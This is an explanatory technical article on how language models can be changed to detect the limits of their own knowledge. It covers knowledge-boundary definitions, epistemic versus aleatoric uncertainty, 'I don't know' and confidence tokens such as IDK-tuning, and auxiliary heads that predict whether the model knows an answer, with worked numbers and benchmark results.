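# Architectural changes that help language models locate the limits of their knowledge

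## What a knowledge boundary is and why a standard model does not report it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one and appends it. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, and its weights, or parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour), come to hold many facts, such as capitals, dates and the owners of companies. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is in the parameters and not in the prompt or a database. This knowledge has gaps, but the model writes just as fluently where facts are missing. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that do not exist, it is well established that models are more likely to fabricate something about concepts that are rarer in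 their training data.

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from what it has learned and those it cannot. A system that could reliably detect when a question falls outside it could abstain (decline to answer), look the answer up, or pass the question to a larger model. Some researchers have tried to obtain this signal by changing the model's structure.

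### Three boundaries and four kinds of knowledge

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines three nested boundaries. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it, since one can ask about the shape of the earth, for example, in endlessly many ways. The universal boundary is the outermost and contains all human knowledge that at least one such pair can test. The parametric boundary contains the facts that a particular model gets right under at least one wording. The outward boundary is the innermost and contains the facts that the model gets right under every wording a tester tries. The model gets a fact right under a given wording if it assigns the correct answer a probability above some threshold ε.

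These boundaries divide knowledge into four kinds, and the survey illustrates each with a question.

| Kind of knowledge | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Probability of the correct answer is above ε for every wording tried | "Is the earth flat?" The model replies no, even after a passage of misinformation |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Above ε for some wording, below ε for another | The same question after the same misinformation. The model replies yes, but replies no once the prompt tells it to think step by step |
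| Model-specific unknown | Below ε for every wording, although people know the answer | "Who is the president of the United States after the election in 2024?" A model with older training data replies Joe Biden |
| Model-agnostic unknown | No valid question-and-answer pair exists | "When did Neil Armstrong set foot on the Mars?" The model replies July 20, 1969 |

The four kinds call for different remedies. Better prompting can draw out prompt-sensitive knowledge, while for the election question the model should search or abstain. The Mars question is an odd case because people know that Armstrong never went there. The right reply corrects the premise, and a bare "I don't know" would mislead. A single signal for "unknown" therefore groups questions that need different replies, and it suits model-specific unknown knowledge best.

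The scheme refines an earlier one in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024), which has three classes (prompt-agnostic, prompt-sensitive and unanswerable) and sets the threshold above 0.5. Both definitions are hard to apply in practice, because showing that a fact lies outside the parametric boundary would require testing the model on every possible wording and seeing it fail each time. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* also lists the lack of a formal definition of a piece of knowledge as one of its limitations.

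Experimenters use cruder definitions. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, count a question as inside the boundary if the model answers it correctly under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. They relate this rule to the parametric boundary, but they call it a heuristic, and one answer to one wording can only test the outward boundary. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, divide questions into those a model can confidently answer and those it cannot. But a model can be confident and wrong, which is the case that matters most. Any detector that learns from such labels inherits their flaws, so it may learn to flag a fact that the model holds and would have given in response to a different prompt.

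### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple".

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (the name "Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men, nea). It looks up a vector for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the GPT-2 model of the study and 28 in GPT-J. The vector that a layer holds for a token is that token's hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

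new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An attention layer contains many heads that do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Several studies treat these two matrices as where a model stores facts.

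Geva and colleagues found that a model answers a factual prompt in three steps. First, the feed-forward parts of the early layers enrich the hidden state at the last token of the subject, here "Music", with information associated with that subject. When they converted GPT-J's hidden state for "Joe Montana" back into words, they got words including *football*, *NFL* and *quarterback*. Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") travels to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that position in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. The evidence comes from blocking connections between positions. Blocking the last position's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking its access to the other words in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35 to 45%.

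Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account does not cover what happens when the subject is unfamiliar. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) give a strong hint in *Summing Up the Facts*. They studied how Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", and found that the model produces the answer by adding separate contributions. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum. Others, called relation heads, attend to "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. The correct country gets the highest score because both kinds of head raise it.

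If the subject is a building absent from the model's training data, the subject heads have little to add, but the relation heads still promote a list of countries, and one of them is likely to rank highest. This is an inference from their result, since they too tested only facts the model had learned. Their preliminary evidence also suggests that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Still, the inference is consistent with results on invented subjects. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports a test of four instruction-tuned models on made-up entities across 15 relations, counting any definite answer as a hallucination. The network represents some relations by something close to a single linear map from subject to object, which yields an object for any subject. The closer a relation was to such a map, the more often the models tended to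 hallucinate, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

The last step turns the final hidden state into an output. The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and applies the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. All of that probability goes to tokens, and every ordinary token is a piece of text, so none of it can go to "no basis to answer". Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. If a vocabulary has three tokens, *Apple*, *Sony* and *Google*, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same percentages, and so do −8, −9 and −10. If low scores overall meant that the model had little basis for an answer, softmax would erase that information.

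A model can write "I don't know", but those words are ordinary tokens, and their probability depends on how well they continue the text, given the examples the model has seen. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* that in question answering, the token probabilities of pretrained models tend to match how often those tokens are right. They also found that small probes could detect some signs of ignorance in the hidden states of unmodified models. But the standard output step does not report these signs separately, and a low probability on the most likely token can have more than one cause.

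### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ahdritz and colleagues use a Swedish lake to illustrate two causes of a flat distribution over next tokens. The facts nearly determine the token after "Vänern is the largest lake in", so if a model spreads its probability over several countries, its uncertainty is epistemic: it comes from ignorance, and more training data could remove it. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural and no amount of data will reduce them to one, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. A model needs to report the epistemic part to signal its knowledge boundary, but a flat distribution does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Li and colleagues link epistemic uncertainty to the parametric boundary, and aleatoric uncertainty, which can come from an ambiguous prompt, to the gap between the parametric and outward boundaries.

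The usual way to separate the two requires several predictions for the same input, each from a different plausible set of weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces the method to work by MacKay, Houlsby and Depeweg between 1992 and 2018. It measures spread by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is zero bits when one answer has all the probability and one bit when two answers have half each. Take M predictions p₁ to p_M and call their average p̄. Then

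H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the weights and represents epistemic uncertainty. It is how much the uncertainty about the answer would shrink if we learned which set of weights was right.

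If two sets of weights each give 50% to *yes* and 50% to *no*, their average is also 50/50, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each prediction alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and the whole bit is aleatoric. If one set of weights gives 100% to *yes* and the other gives 100% to *no*, the average is again 50/50 and the total is again 1 bit, but each prediction alone has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. Most real cases would fall in between. For example, predictions of 90/10 and 10/90 have the same total of 1 bit, of which about 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

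Anyone who sees only the averaged 50/50 cannot tell these cases apart. A standard model leaves its user in a similar position, because it has one set of weights and produces one distribution. With M = 1, the average equals the single prediction, so I is always zero. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) describes the epistemic term of such a model as zero "structurally". The term is zero because there is no second prediction to compare with the first, however little the model knows. This is the best argument for changing the architecture, since measuring disagreement requires a model that can produce different predictions for the same input.

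This method has weaknesses that affect everything that relies on it. The epistemic term, mutual information, is zero when all hypotheses agree, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out, and they may agree on a falsehood. If two sets of weights both give 100% to the wrong country, the measured uncertainty is zero. Mutual information is also hard to compute at scale, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that it has no tractable estimator for networks the size of language models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators perform close to chance when the data contain real aleatoric uncertainty.

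That paper and the one on "reasoning" both prefer variance to entropy for the epistemic part. For one chosen answer with probability p, the total variance is the average of p(1 − p), which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of p across the sets of weights, which is the epistemic part. The coin-toss pair has an aleatoric variance of 0.25 and an epistemic variance of 0, and the contradictory pair has the reverse, so variance separates the two cases the same way entropy does.

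Two papers that both report "epistemic uncertainty" may have measured different things. Some researchers vary the question instead of the weights, by generating several clarifications of an ambiguous prompt. They count disagreement between the clarifications as aleatoric, because it indicates that the question was unclear, and the entropy that remains within each clarification as epistemic. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this reverses the labels used when the weights are varied. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) follows the reversed convention.

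### Measuring abstention and confidence

A model that may abstain needs two scores, because it can fail by answering wrongly or by abstaining when it could have answered correctly. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) defines precision as the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall as the share of all questions that it answers correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

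Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Without abstention, its precision, recall and F1 are all 60%. It then gains the ability to abstain, and does so on 30 questions it would have missed and 10 it would have got right. It now answers 60 questions, 50 of them correctly. Precision rises to 83%, recall falls to 50%, and F1 rises to 62.5%. The same paper also measures how often the model abstains when it would have been wrong, here 30 of 40 questions (75%), and how often it abstains when it would have been right, here 10 of 60 (17%).

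F1 has risen by only 2.5 points, although wrong answers have dropped from 40 to 10. The size of the improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer scores one point, an error loses one and an abstention counts zero, the model's score doubles from 20 to 40. Precision alone is easy to inflate. A model that answers only five of 100 questions, all correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

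It also matters why a model declined. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of 1,200 items, distinguishes between abstentions for lack of knowledge, policy refusals, and answers that the scoring program fails to parse. It includes 240 items with no supported answer, and treats frequent abstention on them as behaviour on a particular test, not as proof of self-knowledge.

Many methods produce a graded score instead of a yes-or-no abstention, and two measures are common for such scores. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random error as more uncertain than a random correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bands, weighted by the number of answers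 in each band. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap in that band is 20 points.

A confidence score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. A model with 60% accuracy that attached 60% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, making the score useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Chen and colleagues asked the model Qwen2.5-14B whether it could answer various trivia questions, and computed confidence from the probability of "yes" at different layers and positions. One way of weighting these probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.72 with a calibration error of 26.5%, while a plain average gave a lower AUROC of 0.67 with a calibration error of only 3.5%. Ranking matters more for abstention, since one can choose a threshold on held-out questions, but users who read the score as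 the probability that an answer is correct need it to be calibrated.

### What counts as an architectural change

An architectural change alters the computation that leads from the prompt to the output, and the signal of uncertainty comes from the altered part. It can take five forms:

- a new output, such as an extra token that stands for "I don't know";
- an added module, which reads the model's internal signals and produces a score;
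- a replaced operation, for instance something other than softmax at the end;
- weights or routing made uncertain, so that the model has a range of values where it used to have one;
- a separate memory, which holds facts outside the main weights.

Most work on abstention leaves the model's architecture unchanged. *Twin Worlds* (2026) sorts the existing methods into fine-tuning, uncertainty estimation and agreement between several models. Prompting changes only the input, for example by telling the model to admit ignorance or asking whether it can answer. Fine-tuning on refusals changes the values of the weights. Trainers collect questions that the model gets wrong, pair them with replies such as "I don't know", and train the model further on those pairs. The model then produces refusals from the same 50,000-token vocabulary as any other sentence, and no part of the network is dedicated to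 producing them.

Sampling many answers also leaves the weights unchanged. In a method called semantic entropy, the model answers the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and a second program groups the answers by meaning. Many small groups indicate high uncertainty. Because all the answers come from one set of weights, their spread reflects the total uncertainty of a single distribution, which the formula above cannot split. This may not matter for a question with one clear answer, since nearly all of the uncertainty is then epistemic. The method's slowness is a more serious problem. In tests by Chen and colleagues on school mathematics problems, semantic entropy took about 152 seconds per question with Qwen2.5-14B, while perplexity, which is computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, took about 10.

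Some methods are hard to classify as architectural changes. An adapter such as LoRA adds small matrices to a model, but it is ordinarily used to fine-tune with fewer computing resources, and the model's output keeps the same form. It counts as an architectural change here when researchers treat the values in those matrices as uncertain and measure how much the model's outputs disagree as the values vary. An added token is also a borderline case. Its new row in the vocabulary has no use until the model is trained further, and that training changes the rest of the network too. A fair test therefore compares the changed model with one that received the same extra training without the added token.

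## Adding an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary

The smallest of the architectural changes is to add to the vocabulary one token that is not a piece of text. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues added a token that means "I don't know" (the IDK token) and trained models to use it with a procedure they call IDK-tuning. If a model is about to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany", it should produce the IDK token instead, which the system treats as an abstention.

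### How the token acquires a meaning

Cohen and colleagues start from a model that is already trained, because training a competitive one from scratch would have cost too much and because a model that already predicts text well provides a rough measure of its own uncertainty. They add the new token to the vocabulary and set its embedding (the vector that represents it inside the network) to random numbers. They then continue pretraining on The Pile, a large public collection of text, adjusting the new embedding and all the old weights together. This doesn't require anyone to label which facts the model knows. For Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the training took 1,024 steps and about 1 billion tokens.

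The IDK token never occurs in the text, so the loss has to introduce it. In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position gives 100% to the token that actually comes next, the gold token, and the loss is −log p_gold. IDK-tuning changes the target wherever the model's most probable token is not the gold one. It moves a share λ of the target to the IDK token:

loss = −(1 − λ) log p_gold − λ log p_IDK

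λ = Π × (1 − p_gold / p_max)

Here p_max is the probability of the model's top guess, and Π is a cap, which Cohen and colleagues set to 1/2. The gold token therefore always keeps at least half of the target. When the top guess is right, p_gold equals p_max and λ is zero. The loss is then the ordinary one plus a penalty on needless use of the new token:

loss = −log p_gold − log(1 − p_IDK)

The penalty is about 0.01 if the IDK token has 1% of the probability and 0.69 if it has half.

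### What the factor responds to

If the model gives the gold token a probability of 0.10 and its top guess 0.40, then λ = 1/2 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and the target is 62.5% gold token and 37.5% IDK token. If it instead gives the gold token 0.010 and its top guess 0.011, the ratio is 0.91 and λ is only about 0.045. The model is far more uncertain in the second case, but the target assigns much less probability to the IDK token.

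λ depends only on a ratio of probabilities, so their overall level cancels out. Cohen and colleagues wanted λ to be large when the model is very uncertain. Instead, it is large when a wrong token is much more probable than the right one, and it hardly responds to uncertainty spread evenly over many tokens.

A model probably seldom gives every candidate the same probability, though. More likely, it has one leading guess and a long tail. If the leading guess has a probability of 10% and is right one time in ten, while each of the other candidates has 0.5%, then λ is 0.475 whenever one of the others is right. Averaged over many such positions, the IDK token receives about 43% of the target and the leading guess 10%, with the rest spread thinly over the tail. The IDK token can thus become the most probable output even though the cap prevents it from outranking the gold token in the target at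 any single position.

### Results for Mistral-7B

The main tests, which gave the model no documents to consult, used three parts of LAMA, a collection of facts phrased as incomplete sentences, and two question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, which GPT-4 had rewritten as sentences to complete. Cohen and colleagues compared IDK-tuning with three ways of getting an unmodified Mistral-7B to abstain. With the first, the model abstains when the probability of the first answer token falls below a threshold tuned on separate data. The second, P(True), prompts the model to classify its own answer as true or false. With the third, a simplified form of semantic entropy, the model abstains unless more than half of its sampled answers have the same meaning.

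Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1 in percent.

| Method | LAMA T-REx | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 71.2 / 71.2 / 71.2 | 52.0 / 52.0 / 52.0 | 35.5 / 35.5 / 35.5 |
| Same extra text, ordinary loss | 69.9 / 69.9 / 69.9 | 52.2 / 52.2 / 52.2 | 35.2 / 35.2 / 35.2 |
| Confidence threshold | 80.4 / 63.5 / 71.0 | 70.4 / 41.1 / 51.9 | 64.6 / 20.6 / 31.2 |
| P(True) | 73.8 / 65.1 / 69.2 | 58.8 / 47.5 / 52.5 | 40.3 / 29.0 / 33.7 |
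| Semantic entropy | 88.0 / 65.4 / 75.0 | 68.5 / 52.5 / 59.4 | 68.7 / 20.4 / 31.5 |
| IDK-tuning | 88.5 / 65.5 / 75.3 | 72.5 / 52.0 / 60.6 | 78.1 / 20.5 / 32.5 |

IDK-tuning worked best on TriviaQA, where precision rose by 20 points and recall did not fall. The PopQA result is harder to judge, because precision more than doubled while F1 fell from 35.5 to 32.5. Out of 1,000 PopQA questions, the unmodified model answers 355 correctly and 645 wrongly. The IDK-tuned model attempts only about 262, and gets 205 right and 57 wrong, so it loses 150 correct answers and avoids nearly 590 errors. This trade lowers F1, and even P(True), with about 430 errors, has a higher F1 than IDK-tuning. With one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each error, the unmodified model scores −290 and the IDK-tuned model +148.

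The token's advantage over semantic entropy is much smaller. The gap in F1 ranges from 0.3 to 1.7 points across the five datasets, and only precision on PopQA differs widely (78.1 against 68.7). The stronger argument for the token is that it takes less compute at inference, because it needs no repeated sampling. However, the model must first be trained on a billion tokens, which Cohen and colleagues list as a limitation.

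The second row of the table is a fair baseline for the added token. Mistral-7B trained on the same extra text with an ordinary loss performed like the original, so the extra text does not explain the gains. This comparison does not separate the effect of the new token from that of the new loss, however, because the same loss could in principle push probability toward an existing word such as "unknown".

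The gains were smaller on a group of mostly multiple-choice tests. Average precision rose from 28.2 to 48.8, so about half of the answers the tuned model gave were still wrong, and F1 rose from 28.2 to 29.2. The method also worked on BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. BERT's precision on LAMA's Google-RE facts rose from 23.0 to 78.1, while its recall fell to 15.9.

### Ablations, collapse and side effects

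Cohen and colleagues also varied the parts of the loss. Raising the cap Π made the model abstain on more questions it would have got wrong, with a small rise in needless abstentions. Letting the factor adapt to the prediction, instead of fixing it, reduced needless abstentions, and so did adding the penalty. Neither change reduced justified abstentions by much. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapses because the model learns to put most of its probability on the IDK token everywhere.

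Cohen and colleagues tuned Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that recall and F1 grew steadily with size, while precision rose only slightly. Recall collapsed in the two smallest models, at 70 and 160 million parameters. These models initially gave the IDK token a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The logarithm of that probability made the loss enormous, and the resulting updates damaged the models so badly that their predictions drifted toward a uniform distribution. At the worst point the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly, and neither model fully recovered. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a better starting value for the token would prevent this, so the cause may be the random embedding more than small models' ability to learn what they don't know.

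The researchers checked general language ability with three summarization tasks. The scores, which measure overlap with reference summaries, fell slightly, from 17.5 to 17.2, 14.1 to 14.0 and 37.2 to 36.9. In this test, the researchers ignored the IDK token during generation because it was likely to appear somewhere in a longer text. The results therefore show that the training largely preserved the model's general language ability, but not whether the token is usable in long answers.

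In a manual check of 200 wrong answers from the tuned Mistral-7B, 68.5% repeated the original model's error, and 9% were errors on questions the original had answered correctly. Another 16% were abstentions in words such as "unknown" or "mystery". No one had trained the model to write these, so the training had apparently taught it to abstain in ordinary words as well.

### Ignorance or open-ended wording

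IDK-tuning treats every wrong guess about the next token as a sign of uncertainty, but most text can continue in more than one reasonable way. After "Vänern is", even a model that knows everything about Swedish lakes will often guess the wrong word. If it gives "a" a probability of 0.40 and the text continues with "the" at 0.10, λ is 0.375, the same as if it had given 0.40 to a wrong country and 0.10 to the right one. The formula has no term that distinguishes these cases, so the token will probably reflect aleatoric uncertainty as well as ignorance.

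Cohen and colleagues partly concede this. They write that the loss may apply to predictions where it is "ill-posed", and suggest restricting it to tokens such as named entities. They also say the token is likely to appear in long text, which fits the objection because long text offers many open choices of wording. They did not test the restriction. Nor did they compare the token's probability at open-ended positions with its probability at factual ones, which would settle the matter more directly.

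The benchmarks cannot show whether the token measures missing knowledge specifically, because nearly all their questions have one right answer and a token that measured total uncertainty would also do well. Rewording the questions as sentences to complete can still introduce some ambiguity. One example in the instructions to GPT-4 turns "Where was Michael Jackson born?" into "Michael Jackson was born in", which a year completes as well as a city.

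Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, later looked for effects inside the network by training simple linear classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct. They report that IDK-tuning improved these predictions and moved the best ones to earlier layers. Their averages by layer may support this, but their table of results for the best layer on each of 16 datasets does not. The mean in that table is about 0.67 for the tuned Mistral-7B and 0.69 for the original, and the tuned model scores higher on only seven datasets. On this evidence, IDK-tuning gave the model a new way to express uncertainty but did not clearly make its hidden states more informative about whether its answers are correct.

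### A token that is never generated

Training on answers to questions instead of general text can reduce the problem of open wording. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SEAL, which is applied during the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. If the training answers contain facts the model never learned, it may learn to state things without a basis. SEAL adds a rejection token and uses the same factor as IDK-tuning, also capped at one half, so that the model can fall back on the token instead of having to imitate an unfamiliar fact.

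SEAL never outputs this token. The system keeps eight candidate answers in play as it writes (a procedure called beam search) and lowers a candidate's score according to the rejection token's probability:

score = log p(answer) − average over tokens of log(1 / (1 − p_reject))

If every token in a candidate has a 50% rejection probability, the candidate's score drops by 0.69, which has the same effect as halving its probability. The new output thus steers the model toward statements it has a better basis for, and the user still gets an answer.

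For Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 67.0% to 64.1%, while accuracy with SEAL was 66.5%. On PopQA, SEAL scored 39.0%, higher than the pretrained model's 33.2%. In long answers, SEAL made up only part of the loss. The share of supported claims in biographies was 33.1% for the pretrained model, 25.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.8% with SEAL.

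Some of the gain may come from the beam search, because the competing methods generated one token at a time without keeping alternatives. *PRISM* (2026) uses SEAL as a baseline but leaves out the beam search for this reason and applies only the penalty.

### Before, after or instead of the answer

Both methods make a decision at every token, but a user wants to know whether the whole answer is reliable. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which attaches one IDK token to a whole answer. To measure what the model knows, the researchers first asked Llama 3.2-3B each training question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and had a second model judge the replies. The share of correct replies is the question's knowledge score. In MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 67% of the training questions scored zero, compared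 with 14% in SciQ, a set of science questions.

The score then sets each example's weight in training. With five samples the weight is (5 × score + 1) / 6, so a fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1 and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. For questions with a score of zero, the training text is the correct answer followed by the IDK token, so the model learns to attempt an answer and then flag it.

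The researchers compared this arrangement with putting the token before the answer and with using it in place of the answer. The third dataset, HaluEval, contains general questions designed to provoke hallucinations.

| Position of the token | Accuracy (HaluEval / MedQA / SciQ) | Correct answers needlessly flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 29.7 / 16.3 / 62.8 | 26.8 / 45.2 / 15.6 | 87.2 / 89.6 / 65.6 |
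| After the answer | 29.8 / 18.5 / 62.6 | 11.4 / 21.6 / 3.7 | 92.1 / 91.2 / 78.3 |
| Instead of the answer | 21.2 / 7.5 / 52.7 | not informative | not informative |

Moving the token from the front to the end cut needless flags by half or more on every dataset, and accuracy hardly changed except on MedQA, where it improved. The likely explanation is that a transformer writes tokens in order, so it must choose a token at the front from the question alone, before it has retrieved anything, and cannot take it back. At the end, the model can attend to the finished answer and the hidden states that produced it. The token's measured probability stays near zero until the last part of the response when the token belongs at the end, while the version with the token in front commits at once.

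Replacement lost accuracy for a simpler reason. A model that fails five attempts out of five may still know the fact, and replacing its answer with the token discards any correct answer it would have given. The last two columns are not informative for replacement because the scoring counts every reply containing the token as wrong. The researchers also devised a combined measure that rewards flags on wrong answers and penalizes flags on correct ones. The two arrangements are closer on this measure, scoring 11.3 on HaluEval with the token after the answer and 11.2 with replacement. When the token comes after the answer, the user sees a possibly false statement before the warning, unless the system holds the answer back.

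Learning to use the token lowers accuracy somewhat. Keeping the weights but removing the token from the training text raised Llama's average accuracy across the three datasets from 37.0% to 39.2%. The flags also carried over unevenly to questions from other sources. On SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the model flagged 42% of the answerable ones and only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Some of the answerable questions may be beyond what a model of this size knows, so those flags could be justified. But the low rate on unanswerable questions suggests that training a model to mark missing facts with the token does not teach it to recognize questions that have no answer.

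### Two tokens, number tokens and markers in mid-reasoning

A single token gives only a yes or no unless the system reads its probability. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, had already placed the signal after the answer, using two new tokens, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident". The model first answers the training questions. The researchers then append the confident token to its correct answers and the unconfident token to its wrong ones, and fine-tune it on the result. They exclude the wrong answers themselves from the loss, so the model learns to produce the unconfident token after a wrong answer without learning to produce the wrong answer. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, by contrast, attaches its flag to correct answers that the model did not know, so the model is never trained on its own mistakes.

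After training, the confidence score is

confidence = p_confident / (p_confident + p_unconfident)

If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. An operator can set a threshold on this score and pass questions that fall below it to a larger model. Chuang and colleagues tried this on four datasets of exam, science and mathematics questions, with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B as the small models and Llama3-70B as the large one. When the same share of questions was passed on, using the tokens generally gave higher overall accuracy than asking the model for its confidence or reading its answer probabilities, including those of a fine-tuned model. In another test, they removed the correct option from half of a set of multiple-choice questions. Although the model had not been trained for this, its score distinguished the altered questions from the rest better than the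 alternatives did. The researchers also set the new embeddings to the average of the existing ones before training, which is less disruptive than the random initialization that may have caused the small Pythia models to fail.

A graded confidence score does not require new tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025) has the model write "Confidence:" after its answer, followed by a number from 0 to 100. It applies softmax to the scores of only those 101 existing number tokens to get a probability for each confidence level. It then trains the model to favour the level that matches how often it is right.

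In a long chain of reasoning, a signal of uncertainty at the end may come too late, because the model has already built on the doubtful step. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning, when a system could still look something up. The marker is a string of text and need not be a new vocabulary entry, so this is at most a borderline change of architecture. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for each response. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Under these rewards, writing the marker gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%.

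Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% before training to 59% after it. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain is probably due to formatting, since only 59% of the untrained model's responses ended with an answer in the required form, compared with nearly 100% after training. The first marker could appear anywhere in the response and did not cluster at the end. Guo and colleagues added a small classifier to help decide when to retrieve documents, rather than relying on the marker alone. It uses the hidden states around the first marker to predict whether the final answer will be wrong.

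## Adding a head that reads the model's internal state

An auxiliary head is a trained module that turns a model's internal signals into a score, such as the probability that an answer is wrong. One example is the small classifier that Guo and colleagues used to help decide when to retrieve documents. The score is separate from the model's word probabilities, so raising it does not lower them, as raising the probability of an "I don't know" token would. The score can apply to a question, a single claim or a whole answer.

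### Predicting success before the model answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built an early head of this kind. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they added a "value head" to models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. At the last token of a question, before the model has written anything, the head outputs P(IK) (short for "I know"), the probability that the model knows the answer.

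To get training labels, the researchers had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1, drawing every token at random according to the model's probabilities. If 20 answers were correct, the question went into the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The loss on those 30 copies is lowest when the head outputs 20/30, so P(IK) estimates how often the model will succeed. The researchers trained the head and all the model's weights together. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, which they hoped would carry over better to new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains.

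The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter version after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither training run included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a story passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
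| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A head trained on trivia could rank arithmetic problems very well, but on LAMBADA it did little better than guessing. Its calibration carried over worse than its ranking. It gave low scores to nearly every LAMBADA passage, so a system with a threshold chosen on trivia would have abstained on nearly all of them.

P(IK) also depends on the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the score was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On mathematics problems, good hints raised the score more than misleading ones, and hints from unrelated problems lowered it. This is the right behaviour for deciding whether to answer, but it means that P(IK) measures the chance of success with a given prompt,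 which depends on more than the model's parametric knowledge.

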